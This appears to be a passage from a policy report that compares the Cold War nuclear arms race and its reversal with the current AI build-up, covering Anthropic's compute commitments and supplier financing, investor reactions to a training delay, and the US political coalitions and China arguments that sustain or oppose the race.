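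Local jobs seem to have delayed cuts and influenced where they fell, but not to have sustained the arms race by themselves. By the late 1990s, real spending on weapons procurement had fallen by about two-thirds from its mid-1980s peak, while Congress closed bases and suppliers merged. Suppliers and their allies saved some individual programmes, but they could not prevent the overall fall in spending once most politicians had stopped fearing the Soviet Union.

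### The Soviet military-industrial bloc

The Soviet Union also kept building, though it had no shareholders, contested elections or private contractors. The Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries that made weapons, and a senior Communist Party official oversaw them. Dmitry Ustinov ran arms production under Stalin, later held that party post, and was defence minister from 1976 until his death in 1984. The weapons ministries had first claim on scarce materials and skilled workers, and few civilians knew enough to question their requests.

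Soviet design bureaus competed much as American companies did. In the late 1960s Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei each promoted a new missile, backed by different patrons in the leadership. Insiders called the dispute a "little civil war". Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, settled it by letting both go ahead, and the military eventually deployed both missiles. The Soviet Union reached the same expensive compromise as the American government, even though it had no profit motive.

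Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) describes how new American weapons tended to start with scientists and officers, who then gathered support in the military, industry and Congress. In the Soviet Union, major new programmes usually needed a decision from top leaders, often in response to something the Americans had done. Secrecy and central control protected the Soviet build-up from public criticism, but they also meant that a leader who wanted to change course had fewer people to persuade.

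### How Gorbachev overcame his opponents

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. He wanted to modernise an economy that had been slowing for more than a decade, but the military took perhaps 15–20% of national output, compared with about 6% in the United States. He also thought nuclear war was a real danger, and the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986 strengthened that view. His advisers argued that the Soviet Union needed only "reasonable sufficiency", meaning enough force to deter an attack without matching every American weapon.

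Gorbachev took on the military-industrial bloc gradually. In July 1985 he removed Grigory Romanov, the party official responsible for the arms industry and a rival for the leadership. He gave civilian scientists direct access to him, which broke the military's monopoly on advice. They told him that the Soviet Union could defeat Reagan's planned missile shield with cheap countermeasures and did not have to build its own. He also brought Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, into the arms talks so that the armed forces shared responsibility for the government's offers.

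Luck helped too. In May 1987 Mathias Rust, a West German teenager, flew a small plane through Soviet air defences and landed beside Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and remove senior officers. In December 1988 he announced at the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without waiting for the West.

Gorbachev's opponents lost these arguments but kept their posts and remained resentful. In August 1991 the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and Oleg Baklanov, a former head of the arms industry, joined an attempt to overthrow him. The coup collapsed within three days. If it had succeeded, much of the reversal might have stopped, because START I had been signed only three weeks earlier and neither legislature had ratified it.

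### From the INF Treaty to the withdrawals of 1991

The first treaty to abolish a whole class of nuclear weapons began as a proposal Ronald Reagan made in 1981. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had started deploying a new missile, the SS-20, aimed mainly at western Europe, and the NATO allies planned to answer with American missiles. Under Reagan's "zero option", the allies would cancel their deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped its missiles. Some supporters of the proposal expected Moscow to refuse, and it did. The American missiles arrived in late 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks.

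Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on far larger cuts at Reykjavik in October 1986, but the talks failed over Reagan's missile shield. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that a deal on medium-range missiles also limit the shield. That December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Each country also let the other's inspectors monitor a missile factory, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. The zero option suggests that even an offer made partly for show, as Churchill's naval holiday may have been, can become a treaty once the other side accepts it.

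The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers carrying 6,000 warheads, though its counting rules understated the number of bombs on aircraft. Because the Soviet Union broke up that December, the treaty came into force only in December 1994, after Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had agreed to give up the weapons on their territory.

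The fastest cuts came without a treaty. After the failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, American officials worried about who controlled the thousands of short-range Soviet warheads spread across several republics. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and destroy them, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took bombers off alert. His staff had prepared the plan in about three weeks. Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals, and Bush and the new Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced further cuts in January 1992.

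The American stockpile fell from about 19,000 warheads in September 1991 to about 13,700 a year later, according to the Pentagon. By the time START I came into force, the stockpile was around half its 1989 size. The National Academies found that short-range warheads declined much more sharply than long-range ones.

The two governments moved quickly but agreed on no inspections, so nobody could confirm what Russia had destroyed. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it still has 1,794 non-strategic warheads, the category that includes these short-range weapons. As for the treaties, Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required anyone to destroy warheads, only to limit or scrap the missiles and aircraft that carry them.

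### Leaders, money, protest or the end of the rivalry?

Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2000) argue that economic decline left the Soviet Union little choice but to retreat. Decline did give Gorbachev a motive, and it weakened his critics, who had no convincing plan of their own. But the economy had been slowing since the 1970s, and Brezhnev had continued the build-up. Nuclear weapons took only a minority of the military budget, so a leader who only wanted to save money would have cut tanks and soldiers first. Estimates show Soviet military spending still rising in Gorbachev's first years.

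Leadership explains the timing better. Archie Brown's *The Gorbachev Factor* (1996) stresses that the other candidates for Soviet leader in 1985 were unlikely to take the same course. Gorbachev also needed a partner, and Reagan disliked nuclear weapons far more than most of his officials did. A different American president might have dismissed the Soviet offers as propaganda.

Protesters had a smaller and less direct effect. Around a million people marched in New York in June 1982 for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and huge crowds opposed the new missiles in western Europe. They failed to stop the deployment, but European governments under pressure from protesters wanted Washington to offer negotiations, which helped to produce the zero option. Supporters of the deployment argue that Moscow would never have given up its SS-20s if NATO had yielded to the protests. Both claims may be correct,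 since the missiles gave Moscow a reason to accept an offer that the protests had helped to produce.

The end of the rivalry probably accounts for most of the warheads removed, although officials often credit arms control agreements. Kristensen and colleagues find that the overwhelming share of the reduction took place in the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow no longer expected to fight. But the end of the rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because the INF Treaty came two years before the Berlin Wall fell and helped to build the trust that ended the rivalry. Even after relations improved, both countries kept thousands of weapons, along with the laboratories and factories needed to maintain them.

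### What has returned

Most of the treaties are not in force today. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences in 2002, and in 2019 it left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. START II, which would have eliminated land-based missiles with multiple warheads, never took effect. Russia withdrew from it in 2002, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

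New START, signed in 2010, set the last limits. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. The treaty expired in February 2026. Russia said it would respect the main limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that the United States was not interested in Russia's proposal to preserve the limits and wanted a better agreement that included China. Six months after the treaty expired, a source told the newspaper that the two countries were not discussing the subject.

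The loss of information may matter as much as the loss of the limits, because less reliable figures make it easier to believe in another missile gap. Kristensen and Korda used to draw on data that the two governments published under the treaty, and now have to rely more on estimates.

The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they retired earlier. Usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, though part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russian forces rather than new weapons. China went from about 600 warheads to 620 and now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. Its arsenal is still about a sixth the size of the American stockpile, and Beijing gives this as its reason for refusing to join three-way reduction talks.

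On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. They also declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, points out that Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the same statement 41 years earlier. It took them another two years and a Soviet concession on missile defence to sign a treaty.

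## Which suppliers and investors depend on the AI build-up?

The suppliers behind the AI build-up depend on private companies, which pay them out of sales, share issues and loans, whereas American makers of nuclear weapons sold only to the government. AI developers rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies, which buy the chips and the data centres. Lenders and shareholders invest at almost every stage.

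The best public evidence on these arrangements is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has so far filed only confidentially, so outsiders know much less about what it owes. Anthropic's figures cover only part of the industry, but they show how the contracts work and who would lose if orders fell.

### From Claude's customers to power companies

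Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Compute is its largest expense. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

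Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide much of this capacity. Since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented Nvidia chips from SpaceX, which owns large data centres. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic could also spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, through 2033 and 2034.

The cloud companies pass much of the money on to suppliers through their capital spending. They buy chips from Nvidia and AMD. Amazon also designs its own chips, called Trainium, and Google designs TPUs, which Broadcom helps to develop and supply. Most of these chip designers rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced chips, and on a few companies, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for the fast memory that goes with them.

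Some builders and power companies now depend more directly on Anthropic. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners provide the land, electricity and staff to run a data centre, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), which relays a Fortune report, puts the payments under Anthropic's five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. These partners rely on a young company to pay them, whereas a builder working for Amazon or Google has a customer with large profits from other businesses.

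### Paying for capacity whether or not it is used

A cloud company that builds a data centre for one customer wants a guarantee of payment, usually a take-or-pay contract, which sets a minimum that the customer owes even if it uses less. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes one between Anthropic and Amazon that runs to April 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed $110 billion, it must pay Amazon the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach.

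*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimums for the three big cloud companies, taken from an amended prospectus. The SpaceX figure comes from *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | It still owes the minimum |
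| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | It still owes the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | It still owes the minimum |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | The first agreements allowed 90 days' notice |

Willison (2026) quotes the terms of Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX from SpaceX's share prospectus. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Under later agreements, the payments will rise to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December. If the notice period still applies, SpaceX could lose about $37 billion in yearly revenue on three months' notice.

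Press tallies of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely because they count different things. The latest official total, from a 10 November amendment, is $900.9 billion, mostly for compute and supporting infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). An earlier amendment left out another $150–175 billion of possible payments under arrangements without fixed amounts, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Anthropic could avoid some of the total. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on a confidential draft. Reuters found that Anthropic could not cancel, or would owe regardless of use, about 80% of a smaller total of $518 billion.

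The timing of Anthropic's payments matters more than their total. The company owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion in revenue it would make in a year at its third-quarter pace. It expects total payments to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which leaves about $381 billion for the last three and a quarter years, or roughly $117 billion a year. Annual revenue would have to grow by more than 70% from the third-quarter pace to cover these commitments alone.

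Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it plans its capacity around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the 10th percentile, so that it can pay even if demand is lower than expected. It also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the share sale, so the danger of being unable to pay is some years away. But its compute commitments give it a strong reason to keep releasing models that customers will pay for.

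### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some suppliers lend to Anthropic or own part of it. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023 and can invest another $20 billion. It has also promised to finance up to $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that become available as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity. According to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the credit line opens as Amazon delivers the capacity and closes 30 months after Anthropic's listing. UA.News reports that Broadcom could provide $42 billion in financing and Google $20 billion.

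Money can therefore travel in a circle. Amazon lends Anthropic $5 billion, Anthropic spends it on Amazon's data centres, and Amazon records the payments as revenue. Growing revenue makes Amazon's investment look sound and supports the case for building more. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a customer, a borrower and the value of its shares at once. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the International Monetary Fund fears an industry-wide "triple whammy" of falling share prices, bad debts and promised revenue that never arrives.

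Anthropic also has money from outside this circle, though. It earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from customers who use its models, and it had far more cash than these loans would provide. Supplier financing is more worrying where a developer could not otherwise pay for the capacity it orders. Even so, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have another reason to want Anthropic to keep growing, because 48% of its first-half revenue came through them.

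### Borrowing against chips

Lenders can also finance chips directly. Augment Pulse, an investor newsletter, described a deal of roughly $36 billion led by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. The firms would set up a separate company to borrow the money, buy Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic. The lease payments would repay the lenders, and the arrangement was meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. These terms come from press reports rather than a filing, and nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed when the newsletter came out.

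The separate company would reportedly issue $6 billion of A1 notes, $25 billion of A2 notes and $4.5 billion of B notes, a total of $35.5 billion. If it repays them in that order, and the lease payments and the resale of the chips bring in only $30 billion, the A1 holders would get all their money back, the A2 holders would lose $1 billion and the B holders would lose all $4.5 billion.

Broadcom had reportedly agreed to support the safer notes if the chips turned out to be worth less than expected, so it might have to cover some or all of that $1 billion. This would make the deal easier to sell to cautious lenders, but a slump would then hurt Broadcom in two ways, because its sales of new chips would fall just as the old ones lost resale value.

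### How soon each would lose

Shareholders would lose first, because share prices react to expected orders as well as actual ones. On the evening of 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, almost 20% below its target for the quarter. Within hours Nvidia's shares had fallen almost 5% and futures on the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on that exchange, more than 2%, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). No supplier had announced a cancelled order. The revenue figure is doubtful, because Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported one close to $70 billion in September.

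SpaceX could lose its rent within about three months if the notice period still applies. Chip designers would probably lose sales within a few quarters, after filling existing orders, because cloud companies can cut next year's planned chip purchases much more easily than Anthropic can leave its contract with Amazon. Chip manufacturers would lose sales next. TSMC could use some of its factories for phone and computer chips, though probably at lower prices. Memory makers would be more exposed, since memory prices have often fallen quickly when demand weakened.

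Builders would have somewhat longer. A data centre takes about two years to complete, so companies with sites under way might keep working for a year or more. After that they would need new projects, much as American shipyards did after the 1922 treaty cancelled their battleships.

The cloud companies' contracts protect them from a fall in use, but not from a customer that cannot pay. The risk that Anthropic could not pay would grow after 2027, when its commitments rise sharply. A cloud company also earns nothing from a late data centre because, as Sean points out, customers pay only as they receive the capacity. Lenders would lose money if a borrower missed its payments, or if a lease ended and the chips sold for less than the lenders had assumed.

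Power companies might be the last to lose money, because they build plants and lines to last for decades and recover the cost slowly. Anthropic has promised to pay the full cost of the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres, but it is still working out what to do about capacity it leases in existing ones. If a data centre closed early, a utility without such a promise would have to absorb the remaining cost or pass it on to other customers.

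### Why owners would not leave chips idle

Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips and spreads their cost evenly over five years in its accounts. That is an expense of $20 billion a year, or about $385 million a week. If the company stopped training models and left the chips idle for six weeks, it would record about $2.3 billion in expenses for chips it wasn't using.

But the company has already spent the money, so it should consider only the costs and revenue it can still change. Suppose customers would pay $300 million a week to use the chips, and serving them would add $60 million a week in electricity and staff costs. The company would gain $240 million a week, reducing its loss over the six weeks from $2.3 billion to about $0.9 billion. It should leave the chips idle only if customers would pay less than $60 million a week.

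A developer that rents its chips under a take-or-pay contract has the same incentive, because it owes the rent whether or not it uses them. Six weeks of Anthropic's commitments for the coming year cost about $8.2 billion. If Anthropic delays a training run, it can use the chips to serve more customers with its existing models or to do other research, because it treats its compute as one shared pool. It used no more than 27% of that pool to serve customers in the first half of 2026, and has consistently had more demand than it could meet.

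Switching would be less profitable if every developer paused at once, since they would all be trying to sell spare capacity. The price of processing text with AI has already fallen 97% since the end of 2024, according to figures from Morningstar, an investment research company, cited by Yeni Şafak. Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan thinks that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending as long as use keeps growing at its current pace. His forecast assumes the boom continues, but it suggests that customers could buy a lot of extra capacity.

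A short pause in training would threaten suppliers much less than a limit on new data centres. Developers would keep paying for their chips and using them, so cloud companies would have little reason to cancel their next order. A long pause could still hurt suppliers if older models stopped attracting customers.

### Did investors punish Anthropic's delay?

Anthropic warned investors that restraint might cost them money. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026), a draft of its prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. The October prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic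 Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports the company's warning that such measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares anyway. *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (Zoller, 2026) reports an issue price of $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The sale raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, but then dropped below the issue price during a wider fall in technology stocks, reaching a low of $73.85 on 25 November.

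On 30 November Amodei announced that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Reuters reported that they were up about 8% in early trading, at $98.85 (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

This rise is weak evidence that investors liked the delay. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. The blog Tech Trenches, which is highly critical of Anthropic, concedes that nobody can tell how much of the rise the announcement caused. But index purchases do not guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile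 post-IPO ride* (2026).

Other news was also affecting the price. Over the weekend, industry insiders had been passing on unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The shares were also already recovering. The reported percentage changes imply that they rose by around 10% on the last trading day before the announcement, from a close of about $82.80 on 25 November to $91.50 on 27 November. The October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, although the new start date and Amodei's other measures were news.

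Even without these complications, a small penalty probably could not have been detected in the share price. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $7.8 billion of revenue in six weeks. At the issue price, counting all the shares it might eventually issue, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. If investors had expected the delay to wipe out all six weeks of revenue, that would have justified a fall of only about 0.5%, and the shares often moved by several per cent a day.

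The share price response to the announcement does count against the claim that investors will always punish restraint severely. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier because of the six weeks, the shares should have fallen by much more than 0.5%, and index purchases would have been less likely to hide the fall. Instead, the shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, about 32% above their level before the announcement. By then, investors expected Anthropic to join the Nasdaq 100, which JPMorgan expected to bring another $12.7 billion of purchases, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

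The delay also left Anthropic's existing products on sale, and investors might react differently to a pause long enough to affect those products. The Wall Street Journal attributed OpenAI's reported shortfall to a lukewarm reception for its latest model, GPT-6.2, and technology shares fell on the news. A developer that missed its revenue target because it slowed down for safety could expect a similar reaction, since its shareholders would lose just as much.

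Unhappy shareholders cannot easily vote to speed Anthropic up. Zvi describes a special share that gives the founders, acting together, 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and Amazon's shares carry no votes. Investors can still sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing new ones. This matters less while Anthropic has plenty of cash, but its commitments after 2027 may force it to raise more.

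### Investors who would prefer less spending

Some investors think AI companies are spending too much. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* describes widespread concern about "massive AI spending" and high valuations. Anthropic was then valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. In its report on the big technology companies' third-quarter spending, Finance.ua blamed AI for a $900 billion fall in their market value. New Constructs, a research firm, called Anthropic's share sale "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility".

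Lenders have more reason than shareholders to favour restraint. If Anthropic's revenue triples, its shareholders may make a fortune while its bondholders get only the interest and repayment they were promised, but both lose if it orders too much capacity and fails. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and Zvi puts the yield on its junior debt at about 8.5%. Lenders could limit the build-up by charging higher interest or refusing to finance the next data centre, even if they didn't care about AI safety.

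These are mostly complaints about prices and financial risk, and none is a call for companies to slow down. Other investors fear a slowdown. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, warned that slower construction of data centres could reduce Anthropic's future revenue and its valuation.

Investors' interests also depend on which companies they own. If Amazon bought fewer chips, it would have more cash to return to its shareholders, but Nvidia would lose sales. An investor in an index fund that holds both companies would benefit from a cut in chip spending only if the savings exceeded the profits lost elsewhere in the supply chain.

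## Which political coalitions sustain the AI race, and which oppose it?

Politicians can keep the AI build-up going even when some investors would prefer a smaller one. In the United States, the White House wants to beat China, the armed forces want better software, many states want investment, and technology companies want fewer rules. Their support resembles the logrolling behind the German fleet, although these groups disagree even about what winning the race would mean.

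### What the American supporters want

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

The administration gives two main reasons for refusing to slow down. One is that China would not do the same. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, said the old order had "hamstrung" American companies without asking whether China would accept similar limits. The other is that regulation would make America lose its lead and let a rival set the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

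Neither reason requires superintelligence to be close. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. Doubting that superintelligence would bring dominance therefore does not answer the administration's case for speed. A contest for market share also has no end point after which the winner could relax.

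AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the idea of a race brings companies government patronage as well as the light regulation they want. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026) finds that Washington now seeks influence over every layer of the industry, which makes US policy more like China's. The industry and the Trump administration have close ties. Krishnan was a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, was a managing director at Scale AI, a military supplier. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

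The armed forces matter more for their political support than for their money. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 request is less than 1% of what the four largest spenders invested in a single quarter of 2026. Some suppliers do depend on the military, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Guarascio and Reljic describe a mutual dependence between large technology companies and the military in both America and China. Despite this dependence, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, then labelled the company a supply chain risk while still using its Claude model to support operations in Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

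State governments want the investment but also want to keep their power to regulate. Ohio has more than 250 data centres, attracted by cheap land and plenty of power stations. California and New York have passed AI safety laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision. Companies still want one national framework, and say that 50 sets of rules would slow them down and help China (The Next Web, 2026).

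The supporters agree on building at home, where each group gains, but they are most divided over selling chips to China, where chip makers' profits conflict with the aim of holding China back. The Biden administration used the race to justify denying China advanced chips, while the Trump administration used it to justify selling some of them and planned to take 15% of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future", while Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD, told the same conference that spreading American technology was a good thing. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger at the decision to resume sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

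### Campaign money in 2026

Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation in the 2026 congressional elections. Both rely on super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before all the races had been called.

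| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter safety rules |
| Backers | Marc Andreessen, other investors, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei, other safety advocates |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Anthropic reported giving $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). On the other side, Leading the Future and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS (2026)). In October it added a super PAC that campaigns for data centres. One of its affiliates does not have to name its donors, so the published totals understate what the industry spends on politics. By July, Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, a running tally of political donations, had traced $207 million from the AI industry to federal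 candidates and committees, including $42 million for Trump.

These sums are small compared with what the companies have at stake. Leading the Future spent about as much on the elections as one 100-megawatt data centre would lose from a five-week delay, based on the Carnegie Endowment's estimate of delay costs.

Win rates are a poor measure of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Its biggest success was probably the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in June. It spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million for him. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in the general election was $4.1 million in support of the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First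 helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had both written major state AI laws.

Donors also cannot be sure that the candidates they fund will support their policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. But a group that wants no new law needs much less from politicians than a group that wants one. A federal AI law has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. American AI companies can therefore keep building as long as Congress does nothing, which is the same advantage the Navy Law gave Tirpitz.

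### China as a reason not to regulate

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a bargain that companies offer governments, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments would drop safety rules now, win the race, and impose rules later from a position of strength. Abiri finds this argument in companies' advice on Trump's AI plan. OpenAI warned that state laws could undermine national security, and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which supports more safety rules than most of its rivals, wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

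Abiri argues that sacrificing safety rules makes sense only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation, and a faster but less regulated industry makes the country safer. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months. Even a lead of several months does little to justify giving up safety rules for years.

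His evidence on the second assumption is weaker, since much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which generally had small effects on competitiveness. If he is right that well-designed rules do not slow companies down, they may make AI safer without slowing the race, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to reverse the build-up through regulation.

In a 2026 paper that Transformer's article draws on, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that technology executives helped create Washington's fear of China, offered their own products as the answer, and used the fear to obtain contracts and resist regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024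 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's advice on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright rules.

Transformer isn't neutral, because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and paid for some of the research centres that shaped Biden's export controls. But the article also criticises those centres and Amodei, which makes it harder to dismiss as an attack on Anthropic's rivals.

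### Are officials sincerely afraid of China?

Officials can sincerely fear China even when companies profit from that fear. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios report that Biden's senior officials brought every background conversation about AI back to China, and were blunter about it than in public. They were still talking to journalists, but they had less reason to perform for voters.

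A government's policies are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. The US export controls of October 2022 stopped American companies from selling their best chips to China, a large market. Nvidia called such controls misguided, and a trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tightening them. A government that cared only about pleasing the industry would probably not have introduced them, although Anthropic and some other companies wanted strict controls.

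The fear also has some basis. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a decade of Chinese planning to move civilian technology, including AI, quickly into the armed forces. In 2018, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders to secure a leading position in critical AI technologies. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* adds the commercial worry that cheap, open Chinese models will draw other countries towards Beijing.

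This evidence justifies concern about a stronger Chinese army and about Chinese companies winning customers. It does not show that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence first, which would best justify an American sprint, or that a safety test in California would help the Chinese army. Officials can be right to fear China and still accept companies' advice on how to respond too readily. If so, weakening the industry's political influence would make regulation easier, but officials would still want some protection against China before agreeing to slow down.

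### Who builds AI in China?

China's central government sets the country's direction on AI, and in 2017 it aimed to make China a world leader in the technology by 2030. Its more recent AI+ Initiative focuses on getting factories, services and public bodies to use AI, partly to help the economy cope with an ageing population. In *China's AI Strategy*, Balavadze (2026) interprets the new five-year plan similarly, saying it treats AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a separate project.

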